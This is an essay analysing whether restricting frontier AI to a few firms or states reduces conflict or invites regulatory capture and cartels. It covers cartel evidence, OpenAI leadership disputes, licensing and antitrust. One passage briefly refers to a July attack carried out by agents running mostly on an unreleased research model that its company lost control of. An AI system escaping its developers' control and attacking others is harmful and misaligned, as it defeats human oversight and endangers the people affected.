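Svolik's mechanism applies to AI companies better than his percentages do. A chief executive can gradually acquire more control than fellow founders agreed to, and secrecy about new models makes this harder to notice. But a dismissed executive keeps his money, skills and legal rights, and judges can enforce a contract against the winner. Losing is therefore much less dangerous than in Svolik's cases, so people have less reason to try to oust a rival first. A single project under military secrecy would be closer to those cases if its members could not take their disputes to an independent court.

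### Evidence from cartels

Cartel members are closer to the case where every seat is safe, since a firm that leaves a cartel is still in business. Levenstein and Suslow compare several samples of cartels, whose average duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years. They also examine case studies of 19 industries with 50 separate periods of collusion. The median period lasted six years, but a few extremely long ones raised the average to 14. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down, while several others failed within a year.

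In the case studies, entry by outsiders was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the 50 periods. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, wars and legal action ended about another quarter, and cheating ended three of the periods. Four samples of international cartels, of 23 to 71 episodes each, are less clear because they count cheating and open disagreement together. Cheating and disagreement ended 24% to 59% of the cartels, depending on the sample, while new entrants or substitute products ended 16% to 41%.

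Closing an industry by law would prevent entry, the most common cause of breakdown in the case studies, and leave bargaining as the largest remaining cause. It might also make bargaining harder. Without the threat of entry, members can charge more and have more money to fight over, although they also lose more if the group collapses.

Successful cartels work hard to prevent disputes. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, senior executives set the overall policy and lower-level managers exchanged monthly sales figures. A firm that sold more than its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota. In their later study, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up. Retaliation against suspected cheats made a natural breakup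 more likely.

AI companies could copy some of this. If one of them used more than its agreed computing budget, it could use that much less the following year. But it would keep what it had learned from the extra training, so the compensation would be less complete than with citric acid.

The samples are not random. Many come from prosecutors, who may never find the most discreet cartels, and the case studies favour industries with unusually long or eventful histories. Levenstein and Suslow also exclude cartels run by states, such as the oil exporters' group OPEC, because governments have goals besides profit. Still, the durations are a useful rough guide. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants would be short for a cartel, but the halt of possibly several decades that Scher and colleagues propose would have to outlast nearly all cartels.

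### The OpenAI founders' fight for control

The best-documented conflict inside an AI organisation began among OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk helped to start the organisation as a non-profit in 2015 and contributed $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). By 2017 he and three other founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, thought they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but they disagreed about who would control it.

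Their e-mails later became exhibits in court. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, and wrote in September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They feared he would keep this control once the company neared AGI, whatever he intended at the time. This is the problem in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where a member with enough power cannot credibly promise not to use it.

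Musk had told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied by e-mail that they disagreed, because they thought a company on track to build AGI would matter much more than any individual who might leave. They also asked Altman in the e-mail why the chief executive title was so important to him. Musk answered that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying, because he did not want to pay for work they might use to create a start-up.

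In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The other three refused, and he left the board that year. The dispute over control ended with him founding a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

The conflict also ended in court in 2024, when Musk sued, arguing that OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a non-profit. He asked for up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's lawyers countered that he had proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided he kept control. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the sum as $150 billion and reports that he also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the company's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the case a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

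On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Neither decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The rest of the case was continuing as of August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims, citing fierce competition in AI. OpenAI has countersued, and a mediator is trying to settle all the claims together. By August, Musk had announced an appeal against the May verdict but had not filed it.

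Other lawsuits between the two companies concern staff and business partners. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining xAI's trade secrets by hiring its employees. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the claim because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It was the second dismissal, and xAI has appealed. In a Texas case, xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple over the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone but kept suing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

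Musk's departure ended his fight for control inside OpenAI, but the conflict has continued for more than eight years and is now between two competing companies.

### The departures that founded Anthropic

Another group left OpenAI with much less trouble. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, resigned in December 2020 after disagreements about how the company should develop and release AI. He and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 with several other former employees. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that arguing with someone else's vision was "incredibly unproductive", and that people with a different vision should pursue it with colleagues they trust.

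No court case followed when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The people who disagreed about OpenAI's direction no longer had to share an organisation, and each side could test its ideas. But the split also created another developer, which adds to the pressure to race. Anthropic has since committed to embedded evaluators before other developers did, so the split did more than add a competitor.

Three of the six executives who signed the White House Accord (Brockman, Amodei and Musk) had worked at OpenAI. A closed group that brought them back together would need to contain disputes that OpenAI could not.

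### Altman's removal and return

Three of the founders who had resisted Musk in 2017 also fell out. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors of OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned the same day.

Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that, before Altman's dismissal, he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He also testified that, after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the merger did not happen.

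Helen Toner, another director who voted for the removal, said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require it. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority.

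The four directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but not enough power to keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

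In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, members who lose a vote lose all their power. Altman kept his when OpenAI's board dismissed him, because nearly everyone the company needed was prepared to leave with him. It is therefore hard to say in advance which coalition inside an AI company is self-enforcing. Board seats are public, but nobody knows how many engineers would follow an executive out until the board dismisses one.

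Given this, Musk's remark about the power to leave seems perceptive. Sutskever and Brockman may still be right about a later stage, when AI does much of the research and a company can keep operating after most of its staff leave.

Senior people kept leaving after the crisis. Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, left that September and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. They did not all leave over the same dispute, but their departures show how easily senior people at an AI company can become its competitors.

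### What barring exit would have changed

Suppose the law had allowed only OpenAI to develop frontier AI from the beginning. Musk could not have founded xAI, and Amodei and his colleagues could not have founded Anthropic. Fewer companies would have competed, but people who lost an argument at OpenAI would have had to stay and keep fighting, leave the field, or ask the government to take their side.

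In 2017 a ban on rivals would have made control of OpenAI more valuable, which would have made each side less willing to give in. It might also have strengthened Musk's position, since the other founders depended on his money and could not have started a competing company if he withdrew it. But Musk might have compromised if leaving meant losing all influence over frontier AI. Nobody can tell from the e-mails which effect would have been stronger.

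The consequences of closing the group are easier to guess for 2020. Amodei and his colleagues would probably have stayed at OpenAI as an internal opposition or taken other jobs. By staying, they could have examined OpenAI's systems from inside and might have made its releases more cautious. Either way, they could not have shown that a separate company with different priorities could reach the frontier.

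Closing the group before 2023 would mainly have weakened the OpenAI employees' threat to resign over Sam Altman's dismissal. Microsoft could not have offered them equivalent work, because nobody outside the group would have had permission to do it. They could still have resigned together and stopped OpenAI's research for a while, but they would have lost much more by doing so, which would have made the dismissal more likely to last.

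A ban on leaving would have helped whoever held formal control at the time. People who think the directors were right in 2023 may welcome that, but the same rule could also have helped Musk keep control in 2018 if the other founders had accepted his terms.

Companies can limit exit without closing the industry. They can protect trade secrets, and some American states let employers forbid former staff to work for a competitor. California, where most of these companies are based, generally does not. If employees may leave but may not take model weights or secret methods, they remain a check on their employer and take longer to become rivals.

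The risk of internal conflict also depends on how many developers the law permits. If a law allowed five companies to develop frontier AI, a dissatisfied researcher at one could move to any of the other four. If it allowed only one project, the researcher would have nowhere else to go. A single project would therefore carry the highest risk of serious internal conflict, even though it would do the most to end the race.

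### Conditions for firms and for states

Closing the group is likely to reduce conflict among its member firms if an outside authority protects each member's place in it. Members should not be able to expel one another without the consent of a court or regulator, because otherwise each has to worry that others might join together against it. They also need to agree on a rule for changing shares as computing power and revenue shift, before anyone knows who will benefit. Many such agreements would break antitrust law without government permission, and judges would not enforce an illegal agreement.

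Staff should be free to move between members and to report problems to the regulator. People who lose an argument could then leave or report their concerns instead of plotting against their leaders. The terms would need to protect genuine secrets, and someone other than the companies should decide which secrets are genuine. Staff on a single project would have no other member to move to, so its leaders would need stronger independent oversight than the leaders of any one of five companies.

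No court can force powerful states to keep a bargain, so their agreement has to be self-enforcing. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a council of two is unstable when one member has more than half of the power, as is nearly always the case, because the stronger member can strip the weaker of its power. The United States and China, the members of the proposed council, can't safely do that to each other because both have nuclear weapons. It is more likely that one of them would leave or cheat. This could change if one gained AI powerful enough to seize control by force.

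Adding a third state can help if it has enough power to join either of the other two and outweigh the one that breaks the agreement. With power of 5, 4 and 2, for example, any two states together outweigh the remaining one. This works only if the third state is independent enough to side with either of the others, which a close ally of one would not be.

Agreement between states also lasts only as long as each can respond to a breach. The same was true of a chemical cartel in which the American company Dow had agreed with German producers to stay out of certain bromine markets. When war prevented the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for a breach, and Dow began selling in those markets. A state that was pulling far ahead in AI might similarly stop fearing its partners. One that was gaining strength might demand better terms and leave if it did not get them, as Japan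 did with the naval limits of the 1930s. A closed group of states therefore needs inspections that reveal a growing lead early, and regular dates for renegotiating the terms while every member still has something to lose by leaving.

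## Does restriction help leading companies capture their regulators?

An authority that protects the members of a closed group also decides who stays out, so the members have a strong reason to influence it. A rule that protects the public can also benefit a large company. The fact that leading companies would profit from a new rule, which critics often cite as evidence of capture, therefore shows only that the companies have a motive.

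In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited, Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's own efforts caused the move. There is a lot of evidence that frontier AI companies try to influence policy, but much less that they have changed a rule against the public interest, partly because the United States has few binding rules on frontier AI.

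### Barriers to entry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated American airlines since 1938 without allowing a single new trunk airline to start.

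Suppose a barrier to entry costs 100 million customers $2 a year each, and five companies share the resulting $200 million equally. Each company gains $40 million a year, so it can afford extensive lobbying to keep the barrier. A customer has little reason to spend time fighting it to save $2. The start-ups that the barrier keeps out would lose the most, but many of them do not exist yet and so cannot lobby against it. If fewer companies shared the $200 million, each would gain more and have a stronger reason to lobby.

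Stigler's theory doesn't always predict the outcome. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones opposed it.

Companies outside AI may also want to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names schools, universities, health care, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens, and uses this as an argument against a central government regulator. Such groups would probably want the regulator to hold AI back, so they could end up on the same side as safety campaigners or AI companies that want fewer rivals.

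### Costs that stay the same as a company grows

A company may gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule drives out competitors. Suppose a law requires every developer to have an annual audit and a team to report incidents, at a cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million. If the start-up was earning $4 million a year in profit, it now loses $1 million a year and may close. If start-ups like it would have taken 1% of the large company's revenue, the law saves that company $500 million a year in revenue, 100 times what it pays to comply.

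A compulsory wait costs a large company more in lost sales than it costs a small one. But a start-up with a year's cash in the bank spends a fifth of it during a 75-day wait.

Regulation can help large companies even when they didn't seek it. Large internet companies lobbied to weaken Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, yet Google and Facebook gained market share after enforcement began in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU residents. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

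### Information and staff

The company that built a frontier model holds most of what a regulator needs to know about it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can follow from good intentions when policymakers recognise their own ignorance and seek expertise, which comes from dominant technology companies with interests of their own. Companies can also supply too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes agencies that receive so much technical material that only well-funded groups can keep up with the process.

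*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other groups wanted. Businesses may have sent better evidence, so the finding doesn't prove that the changes hurt the public.

Staff who move between government and industry are another source of influence. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by 24% on average when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection. A government that needs people who understand frontier AI will have to hire many of them from a few companies, and some will hope to go back.

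### Evaluators and who pays them

An outside evaluator can reduce a regulator's dependence on the companies, unless the evaluator depends on them too. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher.

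In a two-year experiment, researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual arrangement to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the factories did. AI evaluation also lacks an agreed physical measurement that someone else could repeat, so a lenient report would be harder to expose. But an AI evaluator that publishes its findings has a reputation to protect, and other researchers can test a released model.

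The American Conservative alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have financial ties to Anthropic. METR, the best known of them, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The allegation groups together ties of very different strength, because a company that pays an evaluator can end the contract after a bad report, whereas a donor who knows people at the company has less direct control.

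An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to see an unreleased model. A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would reduce this dependence if it also barred companies from dismissing evaluators for their findings.

### What is known about AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts named these channels of influence most often:

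| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials discuss some problems and ignore others | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials inclined to share the industry's views | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Stigler's concern was instead that an industry wants regulation to keep rivals out. The study recorded what 17 people believed about how influence works, but did not measure whether that influence changed any policy.

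Political spending supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, far below the roughly $24 million Meta reported for 2024. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. The industry funds both sides, but the side that wants fewer rules appears to have more money.

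In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer they suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department.

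A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 the department restricted exports to Megaspeed. The order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. But the H200 decision is the closest example in this evidence of a policy changing after a company asked, and the company wanted a restriction loosened.

### The dispute over licensing

The argument over licensing intensified in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, called the lobbying for licensing a form of regulatory capture. They wrote that if the lobbying succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

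They also doubted that anyone could enforce a licence. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and too many people could afford one for a government to monitor them all. Training Falcon, one of the strongest open models of 2023, had taken two months on 384 graphics chips, which they priced at less than $1 million. They expected a licence to gain a few years at most, and only with intrusive surveillance of data centres.

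Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objections concern concentration. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, they share its security flaws. If employers all use the same model to screen job applicants, they can all wrongly reject the same person. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and charities to develop and test the leading models instead.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for scrutiny before release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and a model can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals it. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore act too late. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option. They acknowledged the risk of capture.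 Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gave critics a reason to suspect their motives, but the three problems are real regardless of who employed them.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, because nobody can foresee all its uses. He wanted the law to regulate how models are used. If only a few companies had full access to the most powerful models, he argued, they would gain enormous power over everyone else, and others would try to seize it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, proposed in the Brookings Institution commentary *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that the kinds of obligations a licence contains be enforced without requiring anyone to obtain one.

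Much of this disagreement depends on whether a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability or only when it is ahead of everyone else's defences. If a model above a certain level could help someone start a pandemic, the licensing threshold has to stay where it is as training gets cheaper, so enforcement reaches more people every year. If defences improve along with the models, the threshold can rise and the number of licensees can stay small.

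The events of 2026 support both sides. Openly published models have trailed the best closed ones by months, a shorter delay than even Narayanan and Kapoor expected from licensing. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM, to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models stopped them from helping. But the attack came from agents that mostly ran on an unreleased research model. A law regulating uses does little when a company loses control of a system before anyone else uses it, and a licence required only before release would not have helped either.

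Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the conditions drug-style approval needs to work. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto later steps. It works for drugs because a molecule is easy to identify, the regulator can see that a trial is taking place, and decades of research have shown which harms to look for. Frontier AI meets all three conditions poorly. Most of the cost of approval comes from the tests a company must run rather than the agency's decision, so whoever chooses the tests largely decides how high the barrier is.

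### Do narrow thresholds spare small companies?

Supporters of frontier rules reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei repeatedly says the rules should spare young companies not working at the frontier.

California's SB 53, a 2025 frontier AI law, allows a test of this reply. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

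By a rough estimate, this affects few companies. If a rented H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A company with $50 million in revenue and no large investor will not come near the threshold. Illinois also requires safety audits, which cost more than publishing documents, but the $5 million a year in the earlier example would be less than 4% of the cost of one such run.

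The reply therefore holds for the lighter state laws today, but it could weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $35 million in four years, and the law will apply to much smaller companies unless the legislature raises the threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

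Needing approval could be a much larger barrier than paperwork. If a regulator takes six months to decide, a challenger that spends $100 million a month loses $600 million and may run out of money before the decision. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits. Exempting companies below a threshold doesn't protect this challenger, which is already large enough to fall under the rules and is the competitor that the leaders have most reason to fear.

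*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would set duties according to what a system can do, with the lightest duties for companies that only use other companies' tools. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Companies that already publish safety documents would support such a law if they thought their rivals should publish them too, so their support need not be a sign of capture, though critics may take it as one.

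Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Those changes would put more of the burden on the leading companies, since few others can use AI to build frontier models.

### The charge that pacing would create a cartel

Axios predicted in June that critics of Amodei's proposals would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The American Conservative made the fullest version of the charge that autumn. It argued that developers lose money because each must train ever larger models to keep up with the others, and that an agreed slowdown would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken. It added that new rules would burden newcomers, and that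 an agreement with China would restrain the makers of cheap open models, who may be the most serious long-term threat to the companies' prices.

The magazine compares the plan with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which the US government let industries write codes that limited competition. It traces the agency to Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, whose proposals covered only companies with at least 50 employees. If the comparison is right, a threshold that exempts small companies does not rule out a cartel among large ones.

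Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere competes with the companies that would use the waiver, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome.

One argument against the charge of regulatory capture is that a limit on frontier development would restrain the leading companies and leave those behind them free to keep going, so the leaders' advantage would shrink. An ordinary cartel, by contrast, protects its members from companies that are trying to catch up. The limit would also protect the leaders, however, because a follower that reached the frontier would come under the same limit and could not pass them. Whether the leaders would gain overall depends on how much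 they value a lead compared with protection against being overtaken.

A cartel also harms the public by supplying less of something people want. In a race, each company's speed endangers people who never agreed to the risk, so slower progress may leave the public better off even if the companies save money. Amodei writes that developers could coordinate their pace "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

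That phrase could describe either a cartel or a safety agreement that works. Both remove the penalty for restraint, so that effect alone is weak evidence of motive.

Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence of its motive. Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which a company that only wanted a cartel would have little reason to do. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and some of its lead many times, though this is the company's own account.

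A private agreement could harm the public even if the companies had good motives. If they set the limits themselves under a waiver, they could later extend the agreement from the pace of training to release dates or prices, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. The cartel charge is therefore strong against this version of the plan, but much weaker against a law under which Congress or an agency sets the limits, though companies would still lobby over them.

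### How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal "per se", meaning they will not consider whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

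A court could see a pacing agreement, in which companies promise to slow down together, as a restriction of output. If it did, a safety justification probably wouldn't save the agreement, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm thinks a court would view such a promise very differently from a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own schedule. A company may slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law.

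The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and left that argument to Congress.

Companies can legally take the argument to Congress together. In *Noerr*, a 1961 case about a railroad campaign against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying for a law, even if the aim is to hurt competitors. Antitrust law can stop a private cartel, but it therefore offers little protection against the kind of capture Stigler described.

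Officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a specific concern.

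OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. His view conflicts with Amodei's less than it seems to, because companies can probably share warnings about attacks and model flaws under existing law, as a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity suggests. An agreement on how fast to train carries much more legal risk.

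The possible forms of protection differ in who can grant them and what they cover:

| Protection | Who grants it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Can block both government and private lawsuits over the conduct it names |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Already law | Applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and limits damages if the companies notify the government |
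| Policy statement or guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Explains what the agencies would challenge; courts may consider it but need not follow it |
| Business-review letter | Justice Department | Gives the department's present intentions about one proposed plan |

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a September Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. An exemption for sharing information would not cover an agreement to slow down. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would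 allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver.

The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. One proposed replacement would protect joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25%. The leading AI developers, whose cooperation matters most for safety, would probably exceed that limit and so get no protection.

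### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC is investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes this investigation from a 2024 inquiry into how the companies' partnerships with cloud providers affected competition. A finding against a company in the current investigation would therefore not settle whether a pacing agreement is legal.

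The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

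An agency that makes such demands does not look captured by the companies it is investigating, even if Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force gives the White House some leverage over them.

The inquiry could also produce better evidence than the public debate has so far. Internal documents might show whether companies describe the dangers of AI to their own staff as they do to Congress, which would be evidence about their motives. The inquiry also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Records of METR's dealings with the companies would reveal more about its independence than its own assurances or its critics' suspicions.

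### Fewer companies for a regulator to watch

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work partly because an industry has few enough companies for a regulator to track, though they say nobody has proved this. If they are right, limiting the number of AI developers would make the regulator's work easier.

Restriction would also leave the regulator with fewer sources of information. If five developers test for the same danger and one reports a much lower risk than the others, the regulator knows to check that result. With a single developer, the regulator would have no other results to compare it with.

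A regulator also has less power to refuse approval if the government needs the product. A drug company normally has good reason to cooperate, because its future profits depend on later approvals. But if the armed forces rely on one developer's models, refusing approval hurts the government as well. The American Conservative warns that AI companies could become "too big to fail" in this way.

A government that builds frontier AI faces the problem more directly. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that the two jobs conflicted. The MAGIC facility would similarly combine building and approval.

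An international regulator would come under pressure from governments as well as companies. A country that hosts the leading developers could push for tests that its companies already pass and foreign ones do not. The regulator would find that pressure hard to resist if it depended on the same country for most of its information about frontier systems.

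## How could a temporary restriction become permanent?

Hardly anyone proposes restricting frontier AI to a few people forever. Amodei wants an extra year or two to study current systems, and even Scher and colleagues, whose proposed halt could last for decades, object to building superintelligence too early. But the members who benefit from keeping others out often decide whether to admit them. They may refuse, and if their AI is powerful enough by then, nobody else may be able to overrule them.

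### Why members turn away a useful newcomer

A group may refuse a newcomer that would make every member better off, because of what the newcomer would do once admitted. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. The elite would be richer under a constitutional monarchy, because a middle class with secure rights would invest more. But the constitution would also give the middle class enough power to bring in full democracy, and the elite would then lose its privileges. The elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, although both groups would prefer the constitutional one.

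The same thing could happen with AI companies. Suppose company A is the only one with permission to build frontier AI. Company B has safety researchers whom A needs and owns large data centres. Company C would rent those data centres from B and compete with A for customers. The table gives invented incomes in billions of dollars a year.

| Members | A earns | B earns | C earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
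| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |

A would like to share the field only with B. However, votes in the group depend on computing power, and B has more than A, so B could admit C as soon as B joined. B would want to do this because its income would rise from 4 to 6. A therefore expects to earn 3 if it lets B in and 5 if it doesn't, so it stays alone. Together, the three companies earn 8 billion a year less than they could.

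B could promise not to admit C, and would be better off if A believed the promise. But A knows that B would gain by breaking it once admitted.

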